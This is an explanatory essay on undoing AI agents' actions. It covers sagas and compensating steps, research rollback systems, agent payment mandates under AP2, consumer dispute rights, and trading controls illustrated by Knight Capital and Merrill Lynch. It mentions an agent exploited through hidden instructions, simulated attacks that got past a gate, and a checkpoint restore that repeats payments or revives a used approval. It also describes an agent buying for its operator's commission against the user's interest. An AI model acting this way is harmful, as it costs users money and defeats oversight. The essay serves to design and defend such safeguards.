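Confusing compensation with restoring an earlier state can make an error worse. Suppose an agent pays a $500 invoice for goods that never arrived and records the payment in the company's accounts. If someone restores the accounts to their state before the payment, the $500 is still gone and the company has lost its record of sending it. The invoice now looks unpaid, so the agent may pay it again. It is better to leave the entry in place, ask the supplier for a refund, and record the refund in a second entry when it arrives.

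### How a saga works

A task that involves several companies can fail after some of its steps have taken effect. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed handling long tasks as sagas, which are chains of small transactions, each with its own compensating step. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the method to AI agents.

The steps are T1, T2, …, Tn, and their compensating steps are C1, C2, …, Cn. If Tj fails, the system runs Cj−1, Cj−2, …, C1. It works backwards because a later step may rely on an earlier one. Tj needs no compensation because a failed transaction should leave no effect.

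Suppose a workshop makes a metal bracket to order for $400:

| Step | Compensating step | What remains after compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve a metal blank | Release it | Another customer may have gone elsewhere |
| 2. Authorise the customer's card | Cancel the authorisation | The customer's bank may take days to free the money |
| 3. Charge the card | Refund the $400 | Two entries on the statement, and possibly a fee |
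| 4. Cut the bracket | None | A bracket that fits nobody else |

If the bank declines the charge at step 3, the software cancels the authorisation and then releases the blank. If the charge succeeds but the cutting machine won't start, the software refunds the customer first. By then the charge has used up the authorisation, so C2 has nothing to cancel. C2 must treat this as success, or the saga will stop before releasing the blank.

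### Which step goes last

The workshop cuts the bracket last because it cannot compensate for the cut. Suppose 4% of charges fail and a wasted blank costs $150. Cutting before charging would lose an average of $6 per order. If the workshop charges first and the machine then fails to start, it only has to refund the customer. If that happens in 1% of orders and a refund costs $10 in fees and staff time, the average loss is 10 cents per order.

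Engineers often call a step like the cut the "pivot". After it, the saga can no longer go backwards and must continue to the end, so every remaining step must be one that the software can repeat until it succeeds. The workshop can keep trying to record the bracket as finished and to send a delivery notice. It can hand the parcel to another carrier if the first one refuses it. But it should get the customer's approval of the drawing before the cut, because the customer might say no, and asking again would not help.

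Some workshops prefer to charge after cutting, so that nobody pays for a bracket that does not exist yet. This puts the charge after the pivot, when the cutting can no longer be undone if the charge fails. That may be acceptable if the authorisation makes the charge very likely to succeed, but authorisations can expire, so a three-week job is riskier than a one-hour job.

A saga with two pivots has no safe order. If a customer needs matching parts from two workshops and neither accepts cancellations, the second may turn down the order after the first has started cutting. The customer could avoid this by getting a binding offer from the second workshop before ordering from the first. The second order can then no longer fail by being turned down, so it can safely follow the first order, which is the pivot.

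### What current agent systems can undo

Restoring files is the easiest case. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that copies a file's contents and metadata before an agent overwrites or deletes it. The system does the same before configuration changes. It links each copy to the action that prompted it, and the user can restore the copy with a command. By default, it keeps at most 100 copies, for up to 30 days. An agent that damages several hundred files in an afternoon could therefore exceed the limit before anyone notices.

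Fokou tested Parallax with 280 simulated attacks, and its gate blocked 277. The tests did not measure whether the saved copies could restore anything. Of the three attacks that got through, one deleted a temporary file, one sent a request to an outside server, and one listed the computer's environment settings, which can include passwords. A saved copy could have helped only with the deleted file. Fokou acknowledges that Parallax cannot reverse outside effects and recommends human approval for irreversible ones.

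Parallax also does not inspect the contents of a script before running it. If a script deletes files, Parallax may receive only a command to run the script, and so may not be able to identify which files to copy.

Other systems keep a list of steps to reverse. STRATUS, as Kang and colleagues describe it, carries out repairs in batches and keeps its actions on a stack, so an "Undo Agent" can reverse a batch starting with the most recent action. The system uses a single score for the severity of the problem to decide whether to keep each batch. That makes the decision simple, but a repair could improve the score while damaging something the score does not measure.

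SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance. It records the step's inputs and outputs, what the compensation requires, and which other steps depend on the result. If an airline cancels a flight, SagaLLM can use these records to find the hotel and train bookings that no longer make sense. Chang and Geng report that it is more consistent than language models alone. Their test scenarios included planning a Thanksgiving dinner and coordinating travel to a wedding, so the results are stronger evidence about revising a plan than about getting a hotel refund.

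Kang and colleagues tested an adaptation of SagaLLM's compensation list on simulated customer service. The adaptation raised average task scores in seven of eighteen combinations of model and domain, while POLAR raised them in eight.

Because POLAR looks for recovery steps before the action runs, an approver could in principle read them first. An exact inverse scores w, the confidence weight that the human curator gave it. A compensation that loses something scores w × (1 − loss). With a weight of 0.95, a cancellation with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes POLAR's threshold of 0.80, while one with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.76 and fails. Kang and colleagues call the recovery sequence a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will work. The version they tested did not simulate the state after the action, and it refused low-scoring calls without showing them to anyone.

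*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. It marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. When a user asks for a rollback, TaskVM shows which steps it can restore and flags the effects that it cannot compensate for automatically. In the automated tests, it restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary screen-operating agents restored it in none of eight, because they had no restore function. Six trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but the two failures show that TaskVM's restore function does not always work.

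The strongest results come from *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026), which describes a system that mostly avoids the need to undo actions. It limits agents that repair online services to seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service or diverting its traffic. Each has a declared way to retry, reverse or compensate for it, and the system blocks irreversible actions unless an operator authorises them separately. The rate of agent-caused harm fell from 77% to 4% in simulation, and from 90% to zero on running test services. The short list of actions and the checks on their scope probably account for much of the drop, since a reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it.

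### What the count of 27 includes

The finding of *Always-On Agents* that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback covers three quite different abilities:

- Reverting an agent's internal state, such as a stored fact.
- Compensating for a task that stopped partway.
- Undoing an effect that has already happened outside, such as a payment.

The survey does not give separate totals, but it describes the last of these as rarer than the overall figure suggests. A company looking for a way to recover payments would therefore find fewer than 27 candidates.

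The count is also imprecise. Two people independently classified a sample of 236 works and agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as offering rollback. The broad contrast between rollback and retrieval is more reliable, because 269 works dealt with retrieving stored information. The survey concentrates on agents' memory and other lasting state, so it does not cover all database research on sagas. None of the works it classified reported how often recovery from corrupted stored information succeeded, or what resources it required.

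### When the compensation fails

A compensating step can itself fail, as when a refund times out or a hotel refuses a cancellation. If a saga needs five compensating steps and each works 98% of the time, all five work only about 90% of the time. Software can save its progress and retry, but some refusals are final. In that case, Bindschaedler's system records the failure and alerts a human operator. It does not try to compensate for the failed compensation, because that could start another chain of errors.

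The software must also be able to determine which steps took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting an agent's action succeed and then dropping the reply. The agents completed 84% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered from the lost reply in only 47% of the tasks they could complete normally.

One method, which kept a journal of the agent's actions, recovered 43.9% of the time, compared with 42.8% for an agent that simply tried again. In the test, this method had no way to query the outside service about what had happened and no compensating actions to run. A system with both should do better, but the result shows that an action log alone adds little to simply retrying. The main tests used two small models, though Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between ordinary competence and recovery in newer commercial models.

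Results were worse when a composite action stopped partway through its changes. Simple retries, duplicate protection on individual calls and the journal all failed. This matters for sagas, which assume that a failed step has changed nothing. If the workshop's "reserve a blank" step updates the stock list and then crashes before assigning the blank to the order, the saga will skip C1 and the blank will stay reserved without belonging to any order. *UndoBench* also lists faults during compensation as a separate category, but its experiments cover only faults before, during and just after the original action.

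Even checking that a compensation worked can be difficult. After a change, TaskVM inspects the screen with a verifier that does not share the agent's reasoning, though both ran on the same model in the tests. Yang and colleagues point out that a screen showing a changed booking does not prove that the airline has processed the refund.

### When others have acted in the meantime

A saga's steps take effect one by one, and other people can see and use the results before the saga finishes. While the workshop holds its last blank for a customer whose card will be declined, its website lists the bracket as out of stock. Releasing the blank later does not bring back customers who left because of that listing.

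Restoring a saved state can also erase other people's work. Suppose an online service runs on five servers, an agent wrongly adds three, and a colleague then adds two for a busy evening. Restoring the old setting of five would remove the colleague's servers too. Bindschaedler's system would instead subtract three, leaving seven. The same problem arises with a file that someone has edited since the last copy, but undoing a rewritten paragraph is not as simple as subtracting servers. The software should at least check whether the file has changed since the agent's edit, and ask before overwriting it.

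Locks prevent some of these conflicts. Bindschaedler's system runs repairs to the same service one at a time, and it can do this because every repair passes through it. A workshop cannot lock its bank's records, so a saga that spans both has to tolerate changes that neither expected.

### When the undo repeats an effect

Many agent programs let users return to an earlier checkpoint, which restores the conversation and the agent's working state. If the agent has sent a payment since that checkpoint, the restored state has no record of it, and the agent may send it again.

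*ACRFence* (2026) tested whether an agent restored from a checkpoint repeats payments, using the coding program Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, while none of the ten without one did. The bank could detect duplicates by their identifiers, but a restored agent tends to write a slightly different request, which the bank treats as new. An attacker who can crash the agent after each payment could cause repeated duplicates.

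Restoring a checkpoint can also restore a used permission. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval, the agent uses it, and an employee then restores a checkpoint from just before. The agent again holds an approval that looks unused. If the service that accepts approvals keeps no record of used ones, the employee can direct the agent to use it again for something else.

*ACRFence* proposes a way to stop a restore from repeating an irreversible effect or reviving a used credential. This requires a record kept outside the checkpoint, where the restore cannot erase it. When the agent tries to pay again, the software can return the result of the first payment without contacting the bank. It still has to decide whether a slightly different request is a repeat or a new payment. For large sums, it would be sensible to ask a person.

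### When people rely on the undo

An undo button may make people less careful before they act, and a user study by Yang and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this. Its 37 participants supervised an agent through TaskVM and through an ordinary chat window, both of which replayed the same recorded behaviour. They rated their trust at 5.5 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.4 with the chat window, but their corrections succeeded equally often with both, in 18 of 35 scored attempts.

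Other results suggest the opposite. When asked about the state of the applications, participants were overconfident by 13 percentage points with TaskVM and by 26 with the chat window, though each figure is based on only about 20 responses. Eleven participants used TaskVM's rollback a total of 17 times, mostly in tasks that did not call for it, while two used the chat version's reset a total of four times. The study did not test whether people approved riskier actions because they expected to be able to undo them.

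The earlier formula for the average loss without a check, p × (1 − r) × L, shows roughly how much carelessness would matter. If a new rollback feature recovers half of a previously permanent loss, it halves the average loss per action. If people then relax enough to let twice as many errors through, the average loss returns to its original level.

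## Payments made by software agents

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called dots, make payments. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the wallet was first available to US subscribers on the Pro plan and requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or a face scan. The card network then provides a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real one, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

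Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects its agents to gain more control over time, although some retailers ban agents from their platforms. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that requiring approval for every purchase will not last, because an agent that needs it is only a faster checkout button. That seems right for at least some purchases. An agent told to buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale can't wait for its user to come out of a meeting.

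### One purchase, step by step

If nobody approves the purchase itself, the shop and the bank need other evidence that the buyer wanted it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, provides this evidence through mandates, signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. AP2 originally had an intent mandate for conditions set in advance, a cart mandate for a finished basket, and a payment mandate for the card network and the buyer's bank.

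The current version of AP2, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be open, setting conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to choose, or closed, applying to one specific purchase.

With the buyer present, a card purchase in AP2's *Flow Examples* goes roughly like this:

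1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, both containing a hash of the shop's checkout.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app that uses no language model, shows the drafts to the buyer, confirms the buyer's identity and signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies the buyer's card details. The provider checks the mandate and issues a payment token.
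5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the basket and requests payment.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment mandate refers to the same checkout. The processor and the shop then issue signed receipts.

For a purchase made in the buyer's absence, the trusted surface signs open mandates before the agent has found anything to buy. These contain the buyer's conditions and the agent's public key. Once the agent finds a basket that meets the conditions, it signs closed mandates with its private key and sends them with the open ones.

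| | Buyer present | Buyer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer approves | The finished basket and the payment | Conditions for a later purchase |
| Who signs the open mandates | Nobody, as there are none | The trusted surface |
| Who signs the closed mandates | The trusted surface | The agent |
| Who checks the checkout mandate | The shop | The shop, including the conditions on items and sellers |
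| Who checks the payment mandate | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network | The same companies, including the conditions on payment |

The trusted surface can sign with the buyer's own key or with one belonging to the company behind the agent. If it uses the company's key, the shop must trust that the company asked the buyer. The protocol therefore requires the company to keep this key where the agent can't access it.

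An agent could also try to use one open mandate for two purchases. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every language model as a potential attacker, because hidden instructions could take it over. Yet the rule against double use depends mostly on the agent's software, which must not try again until it has a receipt rejecting the first attempt. Payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates but do not have to. The documentation suggests keeping the agent's key in ordinary code that checks each closed mandate before signing it, which seems essential for large purchases.

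Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. According to Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how users give and share consent, and Verifiable Intent is a way to prove that consent to banks, card networks and shops. Verifiable Intent links the user to a cryptographic key, records the limits the user set, and lets each company see only the part it needs. It can work without AP2.

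Both are still at an early stage. Lumar, a website analysis company, dates AP2's donation to April 2026. At the end of July, it found pilots but no verified use by outside companies in live trading.

### Valid signatures, wrong shoes

Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy a certain pair of running shoes in size 9 if the price falls below $150. The agent misreads the size chart and drafts an open checkout mandate for size 8. She approves it with her fingerprint. Two days later the price drops to $149 and the agent buys the shoes.

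Every check succeeds:

- The trusted surface signed the open mandates after she approved them.
- The agent signed the closed mandates with the key named in the open ones.
- The shop signed a checkout for a real pair of shoes at the correct price.
- The product's identifier is on the list of acceptable items, and the shop is on the list of sellers.
- The price of 14,900 cents is below the maximum of 14,999.
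- The hash in both closed mandates matches the shop's checkout.

The shoes don't fit. The mandates prove that the agent had authority to buy this pair, but not that it chose the right pair.

The protocol would have caught some other errors. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* allows an item only if its identifier is on the approved list, and the shoe's identifier in the published example includes the size. If the woman had approved size 9 and the agent had then tried to buy size 8, the shop would have had to refuse. A mandate protects against changes after approval, but much less against mistakes in what the user approved.

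She could have noticed the error if the screen had shown the size. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it expects to buy, but in the published example the item's title in the open mandate is just "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". Only the identifier shows that it is a women's 9, so a wallet that displayed only titles would hide the size. The shop's later checkout includes the size in the title, but nobody reads it if the buyer is absent.

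AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the price limit as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program writes a $150 limit as 15,000 cents and another reads that number as dollars, the limit becomes $15,000.

AP2's documentation acknowledges that an agent may choose badly and says that the conditions limit the damage. The limit is $149.99 for the shoes. A family holiday with a $5,000 budget has a $5,000 limit, which many families would consider weak protection.

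The buyer's easiest remedy is to return the shoes. The shop's checkout in AP2's example includes a 30-day return policy, and a return works whether the buyer paid by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. However, the protocol's standard conditions cover items, sellers, amounts, dates and payment methods but not return terms, so the agent could have bought a pair in a final sale. Developers can add new types of condition, and requiring a right of return might have been more useful to this buyer than a lower price limit.

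### What a buyer can undo on each payment rail

If the shop refuses a return, the buyer may try to recover the money through the payment system. The rules for doing this vary by country and by payment rail, the network that carries the money.

Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a credit card holder has 60 days from the first statement that shows a billing error to dispute it in writing. Billing errors include charges the holder did not authorise and goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the holder claims that a charge was unauthorised, the card issuer has to prove that it was authorised.

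Debit cards and consumer bank transfers come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act instead. It also generally gives consumers 60 days to report a problem and requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised, but it covers unauthorised or incorrect transfers, not complaints about goods. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, which may partly refer to this limit.

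Instant bank transfers settle within seconds. Under the rules of the two US instant networks, FedNow and RTP, the sender cannot cancel a completed payment, and the sender's bank can only ask for the money back. If a thief made the transfer, the bank may still owe its customer a refund, but that refund does not reverse the payment. UK banks have had to go further since October 2024, reimbursing most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending a transfer, initially up to £85,000 per claim. This requirement does not cover ordinary disputes with a seller.

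A stablecoin is a digital token designed to hold the same value as a currency such as the dollar. A transfer is normally final once the blockchain has confirmed it, and no bank has to investigate a complaint. Some issuers can freeze tokens, which may stop a thief from spending them but does not return them to the buyer.

| | Credit card | Instant bank transfer | Stablecoin transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
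| Time to act | 60 days from the statement | No right to cancel; generally 60 days from the statement to report an unauthorised transfer | None once confirmed |
| Grounds | Unauthorised charge, wrong amount, or goods not delivered as agreed | Unauthorised or incorrect transfer | None built in |
| Who has to prove what | The issuer, that the charge was authorised | The bank, that the transfer was authorised | The buyer, usually in court |
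| Shoes in the wrong size | Weak claim, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered | No claim on the bank | No claim on the payment system |

(The first two columns describe US consumer law. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not cover business accounts, so a company whose agent pays a supplier by instant transfer has fewer rights still.)

A mandate may weaken the buyer's position in a dispute. Card issuers have to prove that the card holder authorised a purchase, and they often struggle to show who made it. A mandate gives the issuer a signed record that the buyer authorised the agent. This helps against a customer who falsely denies a purchase, but it also makes it harder for a buyer whose agent ordered the wrong shoes to claim that the charge was unauthorised.

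The law does not treat a debit card transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card to the person who made the transfer, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Legislators wrote this rule with relatives and employees in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to software that goes beyond its instructions.

AP2 was designed to work with any of these rails. Its first version supported cards, and its roadmap includes instant transfers and digital currencies. Its samples already include a payment through x402, a protocol used mainly for stablecoins. A buyer who wants to keep the right to dispute purchases can use the condition on payment methods to limit the agent to a credit card.

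### Who pays for the agent's mistake

Wagman describes an agent that arranges a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. It buys non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and books a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags without notice. Every payment is authorised, and every company delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman concludes that existing dispute rules may offer some remedies but do not clearly determine who should bear such a loss.

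Banks often lack the evidence to decide. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, PYMNTS reports from a conference held by The Clearing House, which runs the RTP network. AP2 only partly solves this. The credential provider and the card network receive the payment mandate, but the checkout mandate, which identifies the items, goes to the shop. An investigator can match the two using their shared hash, but the protocol does not specify how a bank should obtain the checkout mandate. Even with both, the bank would not have the conversation in which the buyer asked for size 9.

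The shop can reasonably say that it sold what the agent ordered and should not have to pay for a mistake made by another company's software. OpenAI leaves returns and customer service to the shops, so a shop that accepts a return may have to pay for postage and resell the shoes. The shop's argument is weaker if the shop helped cause the error, for example with a confusing size chart or a sales agent that removes the bags from a fare.

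A New York enforcement attorney quoted in the PYMNTS report said consumers may expect the company behind an agent to pay for losses that arise when the software exceeds its instructions. This principle is easiest to apply when the instructions are clear. If the user never mentioned a size, for example, the agent may have guessed poorly without exceeding its instructions.

Wagman proposes settling liability in advance, possibly by assigning each loss to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The card industry did something similar when chip cards replaced magnetic stripes. Companies that had not adopted the chip became liable for certain counterfeit fraud, which gave them a strong reason to upgrade.

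Under this rule, who should pay for the shoes depends on what went wrong. If the buyer asked for size 9 and the screen did not show that the agent had chosen size 8, the company that designed the screen could have prevented the loss with one line of text. If the buyer gave no size, she could have supplied one in a second, though the agent could also have asked. If the shop listed the wrong size, the shop should pay.

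Blame is hardest to assign when the screen showed the wrong size, 8, and the buyer approved the order anyway. Blaming her assumes that people read what they approve, but testers in Anthropic's coding study blocked fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

The signed record may not show whether the approval screen displayed the item's size. AP2 treats verified mandates as evidence of what the user saw, but a mandate contains the item's identifier whether or not the screen displayed that identifier. A wallet that saved an image of the approval screen would provide better evidence.

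Making the AI company pay for every mistake would give buyers less reason to write careful instructions, and the company might respond by asking for more confirmations or refusing expensive purchases. A small deductible, like the one Chan and colleagues suggest for reversed transactions, would leave buyers some reason to check. The companies are unlikely to agree on such a rule by themselves because, as Wagman observes, each would prefer the loss to fall on another.

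An agent may also make a bad purchase because the company running it benefits. OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases at launch, but a company that earned commissions could profit if its agent bought a pair of shoes for $149 when another shop sold the same pair for $110. Either purchase would satisfy the mandate. Wagman therefore wants agents to have a duty of loyalty to their users, with disclosure of paid influence and independent checks.

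### Slowing down payments that nobody can recall

On a payment rail with no dispute process, the buyer has to catch errors before the money moves or arrange for someone else to hold it. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, by the financial technology writer fintechpov, describes an agent that sends stablecoins to the right address on the wrong blockchain. The amount is normal, the address is on the approved list, and a simulation shows that the transfer will succeed. The transfer goes through, but the recipient can't use the money because some addresses work only on one chain. A gate should therefore check the address, chain and token together.

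AP2 already lets a buyer set a holding period by choosing the earliest date on which a payment may run. Without a date, the payment runs immediately. A one-day hold would give the woman a day to see "size 8" in a notice and cancel. It would also delay every correct purchase by a day, and the price might go back up in that time. A buyer who put a hold on a payment for concert tickets would usually not get them.

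Escrow lets the purchase go ahead but delays payment to the seller. A third party holds the money until the buyer has received and inspected the goods, so a refund doesn't depend on the seller's willingness to send one. If delivery takes four days and the buyer has three days to inspect the goods, the seller waits a week to be paid and so may charge more. Escrow also requires someone to settle disputes between the buyer and seller.

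If software runs the escrow, it can release the money only when a condition it can check is met, such as a delivery scan by the courier. The scan would go through even if the seller had sent the wrong shoes. Letting the buyer reject the shoes for any reason during the inspection period would solve this, but the seller would then carry the same risk as a shop with generous returns and would also have to wait for its money.

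Under fintechpov's own proposal, "progressive commitment", an agent takes a small step and commits more only after learning from it, as with the $1 test payment to a supplier with a new account number. Suppose the agent sends a $10 test in stablecoins and the recipient takes four hours to confirm it. The test limits the loss from choosing the wrong chain to $10, but delays a correct payment by four hours. A second test to the same address would add another four hours and reveal little. Fintechpov stresses that the benefit comes from the new information, not the smaller amount. A test that succeeds when the full payment would fail is worse than no test, because it creates false confidence.

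Splitting a payment also doesn't help if nobody checks what each part bought. Fintechpov describes an agent that pays a data service a tiny amount for each price it looks up. Outdated prices look just like current ones, so the agent keeps paying. Suppose each lookup costs one cent, and the agent checks a random one in twenty against a second service that charges the same fee. This adds 5% to the cost. If every price is outdated, the agent finds out after 20 lookups on average and spends about 20 cents. If one in ten is outdated, it takes about 200 lookups and $2. A trading decision based on an outdated price could cost far more than these amounts.

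Fintechpov argues against sending every payment immediately and budgeting for the losses, as companies do with fraud, because an agent's errors are often connected, so one wrong record can misdirect every later payment. Testing only new destinations avoids much of the delay. If a company pays 500 people each month and ten of them change their wallet, ten payments wait four hours for a test and the other 490 go out at once. The gate has to treat a familiar address on a different chain as a new destination, or it will miss the error in fintechpov's example.

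## Automated trading: limits before the order and cancellation after it

Since 2011, US stockbrokers that send orders directly to an exchange have had to run automatic checks on them first, whereas most of the checks that companies run before an AI agent acts are voluntary. The brokers' checks are required because software can place thousands of orders before a person notices a mistake, and each filled order is a contract with a stranger who may already have resold the shares.

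### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. At the time, some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, which traders called "naked" access. In its explanation of the rule, the SEC (2010) gave the example of a faulty algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send $720 million of orders to the market.

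The rule requires three financial checks before an order reaches the exchange:

- The order must not take the customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance.
- Its price and size must be within appropriate limits, both for the single order and for orders over a short period.
- It must not appear to duplicate another order.

Suppose a broker lets a fund commit up to $10 million. The fund has bought $9.2 million of shares and has $500,000 of orders waiting at the exchange. A new order for $400,000 would bring the total to $10.1 million, so the pre-trade check should reject it. The waiting orders have to count, because the exchange could fill them at any moment.

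The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, and can't rely on a customer's promise to run its own. The one exception is that it may hand specific checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to run them. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that it complies. The broker decides the size of the limits. The rule is still listed in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

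### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The router's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop if it ran.

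The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives this sequence:

1. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.
2. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, much as people stop reading permission requests.
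3. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders, however many shares it had already traded.
4. Staff saw a large position building up and searched for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven correct servers. Power Peg was still on those servers, so incoming orders with the flag activated it there too.
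5. After about 45 minutes, the orders stopped. From 212 customer orders, the router had sent millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight now owned about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of the error. The SEC (2013) fined it $12 million in the first case under the market access rule.

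Staff tried to fix the problem with a rollback, which failed because they restored only one part of the system. The old code had been harmless for years because no order activated Power Peg, but by 1 August orders carried the flag that activated it.

### Where the missing check belonged

Knight already had checks on orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that matched customers' orders internally. These checks all came before the router and before the error arose, so they could examine only the 212 orders that customers had placed.

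The SEC suggested a check that would compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the check blocks the next child order. It has to sit between the router and the exchange, because the router is the last component that can create an order. It also needs its own count of the shares, because the router's count had failed. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the customers' orders were filled, but it did not send that information to the router.

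A capital threshold would have stopped the error slightly later. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account would have passed its limit almost at once. Even a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. Knight would then have lost about $7 million, if losses had grown in proportion to the positions.

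Knight instead relied on a person watching a screen. Its monitoring tool showed positions after the trades but not the limits, so the person had to know the limits. The tool sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight also had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm repaired the controls on that system but did not consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. Auditing a past error improves a gate much more if the auditors also look for similar errors that would still get through.

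### Limits too high to stop anything

Merrill Lynch limited the size of its orders, but according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), its limit for one stock was 5 million shares when only about 79,000 changed hands on a normal day. An order for 63 days' worth of trading could therefore pass. The SEC linked the firm to at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014 and fined it $12.5 million.

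*Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a post on the law blog SEC Actions, describes a customer who wanted to trade 200,000 shares of Tyco over a day. A trader instead sent the whole order for immediate execution, and the price rose 4% in under two seconds. In another case, Merrill Lynch used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell more than 99%.

After the SEC began to investigate, Merrill Lynch cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. A limit of 5 million would have let both orders through, but a limit of 50,000 would have stopped them. The tighter limit would also block many genuine large orders. Managers had probably set the limits so high because a blocked customer complains at once, while an erroneous order may not come for months. To estimate the effect of a proposed limit, a firm can apply it to past orders and count how many errors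 and how many genuine orders it would have blocked.

Merrill Lynch's periodic reviews confirmed that the checks worked as set up, but did not establish whether the thresholds were low enough to be useful.

A limit based on a stock's usual trading volume would be better than one number for every stock, but it could still allow an order that is reasonable over a day and far too large for a second. ICE's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016) describes a trader who entered an order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum with less than a minute of trading left. Part of the order seemed to be stuck, so the trader entered another for 150,000 shares and chose an aggressive algorithm. The price fell from $90.24 to $0.01. The first order was about 12% of an average day's volume, which makes the second about 4.5%, so a 5% cap would have stopped the first order but not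 the second.

A price limit could have stopped the fall more directly. If the broker's software had blocked sales at more than, say, 3% below the last price, some of the shares would have been unsold at the end of the day. The exchanges found that some Merrill Lynch desks had not introduced a price check by the July 2011 deadline.

### Kill switches and trading halts

If an error gets past the broker's checks, a kill switch can stop it by cancelling the firm's open orders and blocking new ones. US exchanges offer kill switches that a firm can set to act automatically when its exposure passes a chosen amount. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. The term "kill switch" does not appear in Rule 15c3-5, but the SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt its router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

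At Knight's average rate of loss, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the damage to about $50 million. Disconnecting it would not have removed the shares Knight had already bought, so the firm would still have had to sell them. Stopping the software can also create a new risk. If a firm's software buys $10 million of shares and is stopped before it sells futures to protect against a fall in their price, a 2% fall would lose the firm $200,000. People under pressure may hesitate because of such risks, which is a good reason to decide beforehand what will trigger a shutdown.

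The exchanges also have controls that apply to everyone. Price bands prevent trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% on either side. If the best price on offer stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading in it for five minutes. When Anadarko's price collapsed, the exchanges were still phasing in the bands, which did not yet cover the end of the trading day. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 normally stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

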